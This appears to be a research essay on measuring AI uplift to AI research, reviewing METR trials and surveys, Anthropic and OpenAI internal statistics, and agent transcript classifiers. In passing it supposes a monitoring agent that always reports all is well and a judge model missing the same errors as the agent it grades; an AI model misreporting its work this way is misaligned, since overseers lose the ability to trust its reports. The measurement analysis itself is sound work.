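AI companies often publish much larger numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

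This test measures capability, meaning what a model can do alone towards a goal that someone else has set. The 52 refers to the speed of the program, whereas a trial of uplift measures how much sooner a person finishes their work. We also can't infer that Claude does the work of thirteen such researchers, because the human figure covers only the time needed to reach a speedup of 4 times, and each further improvement is likely to be harder to find.

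To estimate an uplift from the test, we would need to know how often researchers face such a task. Suppose the sycophancy researcher spends four of the forty implementation hours making the training script faster. If Claude did all of this work, the researcher would save those four hours, an implementation uplift of 1.11. The faster script would also shorten the wait for each run, but that matters only if the researcher has nothing else to do in the meantime. Someone may also have to check that the rewritten script still trains the model as the experiment requires, since correctness tests don't cover everything.

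METR's first trial illustrates the gap between the two kinds of measurement. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that, on several of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right on their own. The agents typically left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. A capability test that checked only whether the code worked would have counted these attempts as successes, but a developer would still have had to finish the work.

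In METR's later experiment, people sped up a fine-tuning script with the help of one of two AI models. This falls between a capability test and a trial of ordinary work, because the goal was fixed, as in Anthropic's test, but METR measured people working with the models.

### Trials that people will still join

People will still work without AI if the tasks are short and somebody else sets them. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students had AI and 26 did not. On an easy first task, both groups took about four minutes. On the third, the students without AI took 11.4 minutes and those with it took 5.9, although the researchers did not test that difference statistically. Afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those with it. A researcher who remembers less of the code may need longer during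 analysis to work out why a result looks odd, which would offset some of the time saved in implementation.

Even short tasks can give an unclear comparison. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) gave developers 25 minutes to complete a set of subtasks, and all ten who solved them all correctly had AI. But 62 participants had AI and only 14 did not, so if AI made no difference, all ten would still come from the AI groups about one time in nine. The AI groups also completed more of each subtask, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

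METR is considering alternatives that include shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with better pay, and fixed tasks that developers do not choose themselves. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a trial that ran in July and August 2026, took this approach, giving employees of an Indian IT firm two blocks of seven programming tasks in one day. Fixed tasks stop participants from withholding the work that AI helps with most. But the experimenter then chooses the mix of work to measure, and none of this trial's tasks is likely to resemble a week of debugging a training run.

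METR could also randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up. The results would also be less precise, because some developers are faster than others, a difference that mostly cancels out when the same person works under both conditions.

Trials can also give everyone AI and randomise which kind. In *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, 20 developers used both an assistant that works alongside the programmer and an agent that takes over whole tasks, in random order. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent with a chatbot among 59 computer science students. Those with the agent were more productive but understood their code less well and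 found it harder to extend.

Comparisons like these measure the gain from one tool to the next. In principle, we could multiply the gains together, but only if they describe similar people doing similar tasks. For example, if an old model gave an uplift of 1.2 over no AI, and a new one gives 1.8 over the old, the new model's uplift over no AI would be about 2.2. We could not combine an old trial on mature software projects with a new one on training scripts in this way. The comparison with no AI also gets harder to repeat as people lose the habit of working without it.

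Instead of running a trial, companies can observe who adopts a new tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft after it introduced two coding agents. They estimate that engineers who adopted the agents merged 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. Nobody had to give up a tool for the study, but adoption wasn't random. Engineers who already produced more code were more likely to try the agents, as were those whose colleagues used them, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis accounts for these differences. The engineers also already had AI in their code editors, so the estimated 24% gain comes from an additional tool.

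Randomising which stages get AI may be the most informative way to measure uplift stage by stage. We could assign projects like the sycophancy study to one of four conditions, with AI allowed in implementation, in analysis, in both or in neither. Suppose that without AI, implementation takes five days and analysis takes three. With AI in implementation only, implementation takes two and a half days, but analysis takes three and a half because the researcher has to understand code they did not write. Timing implementation alone would give an uplift of 2, while timing both stages would give 8/6, or 1.33, and show that half a day of work has moved into analysis. The projects with AI in both stages would show whether using it in analysis saves that half-day.

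Researchers who would refuse to give up AI altogether might agree to go without it for one stage, so the experimenter could drop the "neither" condition if necessary. But such a trial would need many projects, since each provides only about one observation every ten days. It would also need a rule for requests that span two stages. For example, a researcher allowed to use AI only for implementation might ask the agent why the comparison model is behaving strangely, and the agent might reply with a bug fix, an interpretation of the result, or both.

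## What researchers' own estimates can show

Asking researchers how much AI speeds them up is much cheaper than running a trial. A survey can also cover people who refuse to work without AI, staff who use models their company has not released, and stages of research that nobody has timed. But the answers may be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reported and measured uplift for the same people.

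### Why people misjudge their speedup

The researcher in the sycophancy project knows roughly how long the training script took with AI. To estimate an uplift, they also have to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Errors in this imagined time are the best-supported explanation for the perception gap. The times developers reported in the 2025 trial closely matched their screen recordings, so most of the error probably came from the times they imagined.

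The comparison gets harder when AI does work that nobody would have attempted by hand. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The estimate may be right, but it can't be checked against a real case because nobody has spent four years on such a job.

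People may also mistake effort for time. Reading an agent's code can be less tiring than writing it, and an easy hour may seem shorter than a hard one. This conjecture fits METR's recordings, in which developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and were idle somewhat more. Testing it would require asking people about effort and time separately, in a study that also measures how long tasks take with and without AI.

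Another conjecture is that people forget to count the time they spend checking AI's work and waiting for it. Good evidence shows that checking takes time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. A person who is asked how much time an agent saved on a contract could easily leave out the afternoon they spent on such a tool, but nobody has measured how often people do this.

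Finally, people may answer about new tasks when the question is about old ones. METR guesses that this inflated the answers in Anthropic's surveys. People give higher figures when METR asks about speed than when it asks about value, which gives the guess some indirect support. But this confusion can't explain the perception gap in the 2025 trial, because the developers had listed their tasks in advance and the estimated and measured effects covered the same work.

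### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked them one question about speed and three about value. For the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and a fraction of the value of their work.

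The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had expected a higher figure for speed than for value, and was surprised the difference was not larger. It had imagined, for example, academics spending a tenth of their week using AI to build small websites that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That alone would give a speed uplift of 3.9 but add little value.

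METR used several value questions partly to see whether people's answers agreed. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half its value in one month without AI. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected the question about copies to give higher numbers, because dividing work among several people wastes some of it, but the numbers were not clearly higher. Across respondents, the value measures were moderately correlated. It seems that people have a rough sense of how much AI helps them, and that the question's wording can move the median from 1.4 to 2.

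METR removed 10 of 359 responses for serious anomalies, although about two-thirds of respondents triggered at least one of its milder warnings. These checks can catch careless answers, but someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles the value of their work can still answer consistently.

One of the value questions also covered other years. The median respondent put their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. METR notes that 1.3x is close to what developers reported in its 2025 trial, but both figures are self-reports, and the trial measured a slowdown. The rise from 1.3x to 2x may be more trustworthy than either figure if people's bias has stayed about the same, but nobody has checked whether it has. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their forecasts match their later reports.

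METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group it examined. METR suggests that its staff, who know about the perception gap, may have corrected for it and come closer to the truth, or may have corrected too much. It also suggests that their work may differ from other people's, or that they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff are closer to the truth. One way to separate these explanations would be to tell a random half of the respondents about the 2025 trial before they answer. If that half's answers fell to the level of METR's staff, the staff's low answers would probably come from knowing about the gap rather than from the kind of work they do, but we still wouldn't know which half was right.

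METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of 10x or more on at least two value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted the claims of two others because they did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. The review was informal and covered only the extreme answers, so it doesn't show that a typical answer of 2x is too high.

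As a different kind of check, METR asked how much pay people would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain, because some people offered more than their whole salary and employers receive much of the tools' value. To give respondents a reason to answer carefully, METR suggests actually taking AI away from some of them for a month, with a known probability.

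The sample is another weakness. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and social media, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to take part.

METR asked people how they divide their working time among activities and how much they use AI for each. These answers are the part of the survey most relevant to the stages of research, but they are still largely unanalysed. They could be used to check whether someone's overall uplift figure is plausible, though they would not give an uplift for each stage. Suppose a researcher reports a speed uplift of 3 and never uses AI for activities that fill 60% of their week. Without AI, the week's work would take 0.6 weeks for those activities plus 0.4 × *s* for the rest, where *s* is the speedup on AI-assisted work. For the total to be 3 weeks, *s* must be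 6, and we can ask whether that is believable for the tasks in question. The time shares would need cleaning first, because by far the most common anomaly in the survey was activities adding up to at least 150% of working time.

### Surveys inside Anthropic

METR's respondents used publicly available AI models, but Anthropic has surveyed its own staff, who can use its models before anyone else. In its 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers, respondents estimated that AI made them about 50% more productive. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, according to a summary, *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025). The share of work that involves AI doesn't measure uplift, because someone could use Claude for every task and save only a few minutes on each.

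Anthropic has also published staff estimates in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each came from fewer than 20 people. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in a post by the LessWrong user wunan, summarized the Opus 4.5 results as a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x among power users. Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated. Power users probably gain more than their colleagues, and in such a small group one high estimate can greatly raise the mean. If one of 18 people answers 20x instead of 2x, the mean rises by 1x.

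Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey when it argued, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the number of people surveyed, the framing, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's decision to count one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, their answers will overstate the risk, so a company using them to argue that the risk is low will be more cautious than it needs to be. Counting a missing answer as negative makes the risk look lower.

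The highest published median comes from March 2026, when Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so Anthropic meant to measure something close to uplift on old tasks. The company expects the true figure was "somewhat lower". It notes that many people may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and that METR has shown such estimates can be too high. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

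When Anthropic first published the figure, it gave almost no details of the poll. Ryan Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that "productivity uplift" could mean several things. It could mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having all its staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could instead mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many staff, which is much less valuable because people have to coordinate. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for the first meaning was about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering.

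Other evidence suggests that Greenblatt's guess may have been too low, at least for later in the year. Kwa estimated uplift from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output, not from self-reported productivity. Every model Kwa tried gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. These estimates assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

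In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis.

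That figure is for the whole company's progress, which also depends on computing power, so we can't compare it directly with the 4x from the poll. Greenblatt's post includes a rough conversion, in which making all staff four times as fast would speed up AI progress by about 1.75x. By that conversion, METR's finding is roughly what we'd expect if staff had become about four times as fast. But with other constants that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, the same 4x would speed up progress by anywhere from 1.3x to 2.1x. METR's finding makes the poll more credible but doesn't confirm it, because the conversion is uncertain and the investigation took place months after the poll, when staff had newer models.

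A later Chinese press article, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), reports a twelvefold productivity gain among Anthropic employees who tried an unreleased model. The figure is second-hand, and we would need to know the question and how many people answered it before comparing this gain with the 4x.

### Asking about the queue

Scientists outside AI companies report much smaller gains. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK. On average, respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. If the work done in a 40-hour week would have taken 47 hours without AI, the uplift is about 1.2.

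Part of the difference from Anthropic's 4x must be real, because many of these scientists do laboratory work, where AI helps less, and few can have had access to anything like Mythos Preview in March. The form of the question may matter too. Someone who works 40 hours a week would have to answer that AI saves them 120 hours a week to report an uplift of 4. Few people would write that down, even if they would choose "4x" from a list.

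Codreanu and colleagues also asked scientists about their backlog of untested hypotheses, a question that requires no estimate of speed. Nearly half said their backlog was growing, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Ideation adds hypotheses to the backlog, and experiments remove them.

Suppose a research group comes up with five hypotheses a month and tests four, so its backlog grows by one a month. With AI, it comes up with ten and tests six, and the backlog grows by four a month. The group can see from its list of ideas that it is producing them faster than it tests them. It doesn't have to estimate how long anything would have taken without AI, and an outsider could check its answer against the same list. Asking researchers about their backlog may therefore be more reliable than asking them about speed, though nobody seems to have tested this by comparing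 people's answers with their records.

A growing backlog has other possible explanations. It may have been growing before AI arrived. AI also makes it easy to produce hypotheses that aren't worth testing, and a backlog padded with those is weak evidence that experiments are holding up research. Nor does the backlog's growth measure the speed of either stage. If AI doubled the speed of both ideas and experiments, the group's backlog would grow by two hypotheses a month instead of one, even though the stages' relative speeds hadn't changed. It would be better to ask researchers how many hypotheses they added and how many they tested.

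AI researchers can also be asked about a second queue, the finished experiments that nobody has interpreted. If the sycophancy researcher has twelve finished runs waiting and interprets four a week, a new result will wait three weeks. Growth in this queue would suggest that implementation is outpacing analysis. Anthropic has described similar problems in its own work. Human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has increased, and staff have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

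### Is the gap the same at every stage?

It would be convenient if we could take the perception gap from the 2025 trial and use it to correct every survey. But even for coding, the trial doesn't tell us what kind of correction to make. Here are three ways to apply its error, a believed saving of 20% against a measured slowdown of 19%, to the 4x from Anthropic's poll:

| Assumption about the error | Corrected uplift |
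|---|---|
| People overstate uplift by a constant amount (1.25 − 0.84) | 3.6 |
| People overstate uplift by a constant ratio (1.25 ÷ 0.84) | 2.7 |
| People understate the change in time by 39 percentage points | 1.6 |

All three fit the trial equally well, and they range from a large speedup to a modest one. The trial was also small, and people may have become better or worse at judging AI's effect since early 2025. METR points out that surveys generally give higher figures than experiments, but that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. Some of the difference may therefore be real improvement in AI.

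For ideation and analysis, we have no measurements of the gap between estimated and actual speedup, and there is reason to expect it to differ from the gap for implementation. A developer who has written many scripts by hand can reasonably guess how long the next one would take without AI, but a researcher who gets a good hypothesis from a chatbot can't know when, or whether, they would have thought of it themselves. They might credit AI with an idea they were about to have, or take for granted a suggestion that saved them months.

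Much of the work in analysis is checking. If AI summarises 500 test conversations in five minutes and the researcher spends two hours rereading the suspicious ones, they may remember the analysis as taking five minutes. But a researcher who distrusts the summary may report no uplift, even though it helped them find the conversations to reread. I expect the errors in researchers' estimates to be larger at these stages than in coding, but I can only guess whether the estimates are too high or too low.

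### The case for better surveys

The 2025 trial gave METR good reason to distrust employee surveys, and METR cited the trial again in May 2026 when it discounted Anthropic's. In the report on its own survey, METR still urges AI companies to run more surveys, but it recommends replacing small, vaguely worded ones with larger ones that define their terms. Another reason to use surveys is that METR expects trials to get more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows, while a company can survey its staff cheaply, even about an unreleased model.

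METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and prioritizing managers or people who study productivity over the researchers themselves. Like the researchers, managers can't observe how the work would have gone without AI, but they see what a whole team delivers and may be less impressed by how quickly one script was written. Greenblatt would instead focus on employees who understand and have thought about the different meanings of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample. That would reduce confusion about the question, but people who have thought a lot about AI progress may share the same biases.

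None of this would reveal the gap between perceived and actual speedup in ideation or analysis. Measuring that gap requires estimates and measurements from the same people on the same work. A trial that randomly allowed AI in some stages of a project and not in others could collect both with almost no extra effort, by asking each researcher at the end how much time AI had saved them in each stage.

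## Records of work delegated to AI agents, sorted by stage

An AI agent leaves a transcript of its work, which includes the researcher's instructions, the commands the agent ran, the code it wrote and any corrections. Unlike surveys, transcripts don't depend on what researchers remember. AI companies have begun to publish statistics drawn from their own staff's transcripts. These statistics cover ordinary work at every stage of research, and collecting them doesn't require anyone to work without AI. But a transcript exists only where somebody used an agent, so it can't show how long the same job would have taken by hand.

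### From transcripts to percentages

Suppose that on day four the sycophancy researcher asks an agent to find out why last night's training run crashed. Another AI model, the classifier, then reads the transcript. It labels the activity as troubleshooting a run, which belongs to implementation. It estimates how long a skilled person would have needed without AI, say three hours, and puts the session in the band for two-to-four-hour tasks. It also judges whether the agent succeeded and counts how often the researcher had to step in. The company repeats this for thousands of sessions and publishes averages for each activity or band.

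Judging whether a task succeeded is the hardest step. OpenAI counts only tasks whose outcome its classifier can determine. This probably skews the results towards implementation, because it is soon clear whether a crashed run has restarted, but it may take weeks to learn whether an agent interpreted an experiment correctly.

In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, the success rate depended heavily on the standard of evidence. A session counted as a "verified success" only if a classifier judged that the user had got what they wanted and also found hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user saying so. Among users with at least intermediate expertise in the task, 28 to 33% of sessions met this standard, while 91 to 92% were at least partial successes. Most of the hard evidence comes from coding. Helping someone interpret a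 graph produces no passing tests, so success can be verified only if the user confirms it.

Anthropic also compared the classifier's labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had changed some code. This is good evidence that the classifier recognises the activity, but it doesn't show whether the code was correct.

Errors by the model judging the sessions can also distort a trend. Suppose the judge misclassifies 10% of successes and 10% of failures. If the agents' true success rate is 10%, the measured rate would be 18%, and if the true rate is 40%, the measured rate would be 42%. A fourfold improvement would look like little more than a twofold one. If the judge and the agent come from the same family of models, the judge may also miss the same errors the agent does, which would make the measured success rate too high throughout.

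### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In September 2026 OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into Epoch AI's six categories. It measured use in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of output.

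Some evidence from outside the transcripts also supports the growth in technical help from AI. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the traffic. This evidence is more convincing than the token counts alone because it shows people needing less human help than before, though it doesn't measure how much time they saved.

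The small share for planning is harder to interpret. Suppose the sycophancy researcher asks an agent whether the experiment needs a comparison model, and the agent explains in 300 words why it does. The agent then writes 60,000 words of code and logs while building the experiment. Planning accounts for 0.5% of the output, but without that exchange the researcher might have spent ten days on an experiment that couldn't answer the question. Agents can also produce pages of plans that nobody follows. Token counts don't measure how useful the planning was, and they leave out planning that researchers do in conversation with each other.

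OpenAI's later interviews suggest that the agents' contribution to ideas may have grown. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind one model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Token counts could understate the agents' contribution to ideas, because a valuable insight may use few tokens.

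Total token use is an even weaker guide to value. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reported that median use in the company's research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Some of that growth may be useful work, but some may come from agents rereading files or repeatedly trying the same fix. In its September post, OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to lag behind its measures of activity.

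The most widely repeated figure from that post is that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human one. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that this doesn't make research three times faster, since the figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that watches a training run for sixteen hours overnight could add two agent-workdays while saving a person half an hour of checking. A faster agent that did the same coding in half the time would lower the figure. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four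 agents running at once.

The September post also reported that, over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This count doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from an hour of debugging, but it does show that many of the agents' successes were joint work with a researcher.

### Success without help

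In November, OpenAI published a second post, with a revised method and a stricter test, asking how often agents finished a task with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results:

| Estimated time for a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates rose a lot in seven months, but they cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed. A change in the mix of tasks could greatly affect the overall rate, because success varied widely by activity. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering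 its answers to users).

Even if those two rates never change, the overall success rate can rise because the mix of tasks changes. Agents succeed 30% of the time if monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks that researchers delegate and serving code the rest, but 52% of the time if the split is even. The success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers who learn to trust their agents may hand over harder work. OpenAI could remove most of this ambiguity by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks, restored to the state in which researchers first delegated them.

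Monitoring and serving code are both part of implementation, so a single success rate for that stage would hide a threefold difference. The 25% for serving code hardly matters to a small alignment group with no customers. The 79% for monitoring is more relevant but harder to interpret, because if most runs have no problem, an agent that always reports that all is well will usually be right. We would also want to know how many of the real problems the agents caught.

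Even an accurate success rate is not an uplift. Suppose a researcher delegates ten tasks that would take three hours each by hand, or 30 hours in all. The researcher spends some time instructing the agent and checking its work, and does every failed task again by hand. The total then depends on both the success rate and the time spent on each delegation:

| Time to instruct and check, per task | 23% succeed | 46% succeed |
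|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25.6 hours, uplift 1.17 | 18.7 hours, uplift 1.60 |
| 1 hour | 33.1 hours, uplift 0.91 | 26.2 hours, uplift 1.15 |

At an hour per task, delegation slows the researcher down at March's success rate and helps only a little at October's. The true gain could be larger, since failed attempts often leave something useful behind, or smaller, if checking misses some failures. We would have to time the researcher as well as the agent to know which row applies.

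OpenAI did ask 101 people for a comparison with no AI, though only a hypothetical one. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's value by about 1.67. This assumes that output falls in proportion to headcount, which is doubtful if a team could choose whom to lose or if a smaller team would spend less time coordinating. Alternatively, respondents would have given up 30% of their team's computing power. Both answers have the same weaknesses as other self-reports, but they do concern the value of the whole team's work.

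OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The company said the increase could reflect more expensive models and changes in how the agents work, as well as more activity. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more research gets done, because an agent that takes a wasteful route to the same answer costs more.

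### Where researchers direct their effort

According to EconoTimes, the November post's section on where researchers allocate their time tallies contributions in workweeks and sorts them by research area, so it doesn't seem to provide the time shares that a stage-by-stage estimate needs. Contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any area OpenAI tracked.

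Each research area includes all three stages. A workweek on alignment could be two days of choosing a question and three of coding, or five days of reading transcripts, and both would add the same amount to the tally. We therefore can't use the 77% to tell whether AI has shifted alignment researchers' time from implementation to analysis. OpenAI also calls the tally a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of their hours.

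The increase also does not show that AI made alignment research faster. OpenAI linked it to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. More people working on safety will raise the number of workweeks even if each person works at the same speed. If AI halved the time a project took and the number of projects stayed the same, the number of workweeks would fall.

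The figure is still useful as evidence that OpenAI responded to a shortage of alignment work by moving people, which a company can do as well as giving them better tools. To connect the figure with the stages of research, OpenAI would have to sort the same workweeks by activity as well. It already sorts its agents' tokens that way, so it could probably produce a table of human workweeks and agent use by area and stage. The table would show, for example, whether people in alignment still do most of the analysis themselves while agents write most of the code.

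### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of all its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, one level below full autonomy.

IT之家 reports that the tasks came from July's work records, including messages on Anthropic's internal Slack. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy assigned the rating. Over 90% of the work reached at least the level at which AI "collaborates", and none of it was fully autonomous. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time, so a week-long task counts for more than a ten-minute one.

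This is a broader measure than OpenAI's success rates, because it includes work that nobody delegated. But the result depends on whether tasks are weighted by the hours they took before AI or the hours they take now. Suppose watching training runs used to take ten hours of a forty-hour week and now takes one because Claude leads it, while the other thirty hours of work haven't changed. Claude leads 25% of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but only about 3% if they are weighted by current hours. Weighting by current hours makes a task count for less as AI saves more time on it.

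A commenter on Redwood Research's blog made a more basic objection, that figures for AI's share of work ignore how AI changes what work a company takes on. If Anthropic's staff give Claude more nice-to-have tasks, such as dashboards, the share of work that Claude leads can go up while everyone's original work takes as long as before.

The 26% could also correspond to very different uplifts. Suppose the weights are hours of work without AI, with 26% of the work at the "leads" level, 64% at "collaborates" and 10% below both. If AI makes the first group five times faster and the second 1.5 times faster, and leaves the third unchanged, the uplift is about 1.7. If the speedups are only 2 and 1.1, it is about 1.2. The index also counts only work that crosses a threshold, so a modest improvement could have moved many tasks from just below level 4 to just above it. The jump from under 1% to 26% therefore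 doesn't necessarily mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

Outsiders have so far had limited ability to check such figures. METR's staff had access to internal evidence when they investigated the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor measurements like the 26%. These evaluators could usefully rate a sample of the tasks themselves and check how often their ratings match Claude's.

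### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic has also reported how often its staff's Claude Code sessions succeed, but it sorts them by how open-ended the task is, while OpenAI sorts by length. On the most open-ended problems, Anthropic put the success rate at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such session dealt with a routine upgrade that had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, when the work would normally take two or three days.

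The gap between this 76% and OpenAI's 46% doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher, because an open-ended problem can be short, a routine one can be long, and each company uses its own classifier. Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. That standard works well for the crashing jobs, where everyone could see whether the crashes stopped, but less well when the user doesn't notice a mistake. If an agent had written the sycophancy project's test script with the bug that deleted phrases such as "I'm quite sure that", and the researcher had accepted it, the session would probably have counted as a success. So a falling rate of corrections may mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, or that busy users check its work less closely.

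The Claude Code study separates planning from execution, a division closer to the stages of research. For each session, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions, labeled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Counting decisions measures ideation better than counting tokens, because a decision counts once however few words it takes. But it gives every decision equal weight. If Claude makes three of ten planning decisions, those might only set the order of three tests, while the researcher chose the hypothesis, or they might include the decision to treat a surprising result as noise. A better version would have the researcher identify, after the project, the few decisions that mattered most and who made them.

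Most of the study's roughly 235,000 users were probably not AI researchers. The study also left out sessions in which Claude runs without a person present, which are a substantial part of Claude's use and presumably the part where people make the fewest decisions. In the sessions it covered, the share of work spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent operating software, which includes running pipelines and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for data analysis and writing roughly doubled to 20%. OpenAI saw a similar spread beyond coding among its researchers. The total amount of debugging may not have fallen, because overall use was growing and people may have added other kinds of work.

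### Academic scientists

Companies' own researchers write a lot of code, so their records may be a poor guide to fields where people write little code. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's study for OpenAI covers 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, from biology to mathematics, and more than 580,000 of their messages to ChatGPT and Codex. Reading and learning accounted for 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication for 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026).

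Reading counts toward whichever stage it supports, so the 28% is split among the stages in unknown proportions, and writing has no stage of its own.

Ideas are much more visible here than in OpenAI's token counts. About 68% of the scientists used the tools to explore or refine research ideas, defined as sending at least three such messages during the study. Planning made up a minimal share among OpenAI's researchers, but the difference is probably partly due to the units. A scientist who sends three messages about ideas and a thousand about code counts fully towards the 68%. The study also included ordinary chat, where people may be more inclined to think aloud than with a coding agent. We can't conclude from the two figures that academics rely more on AI for ideas than OpenAI's staff do.

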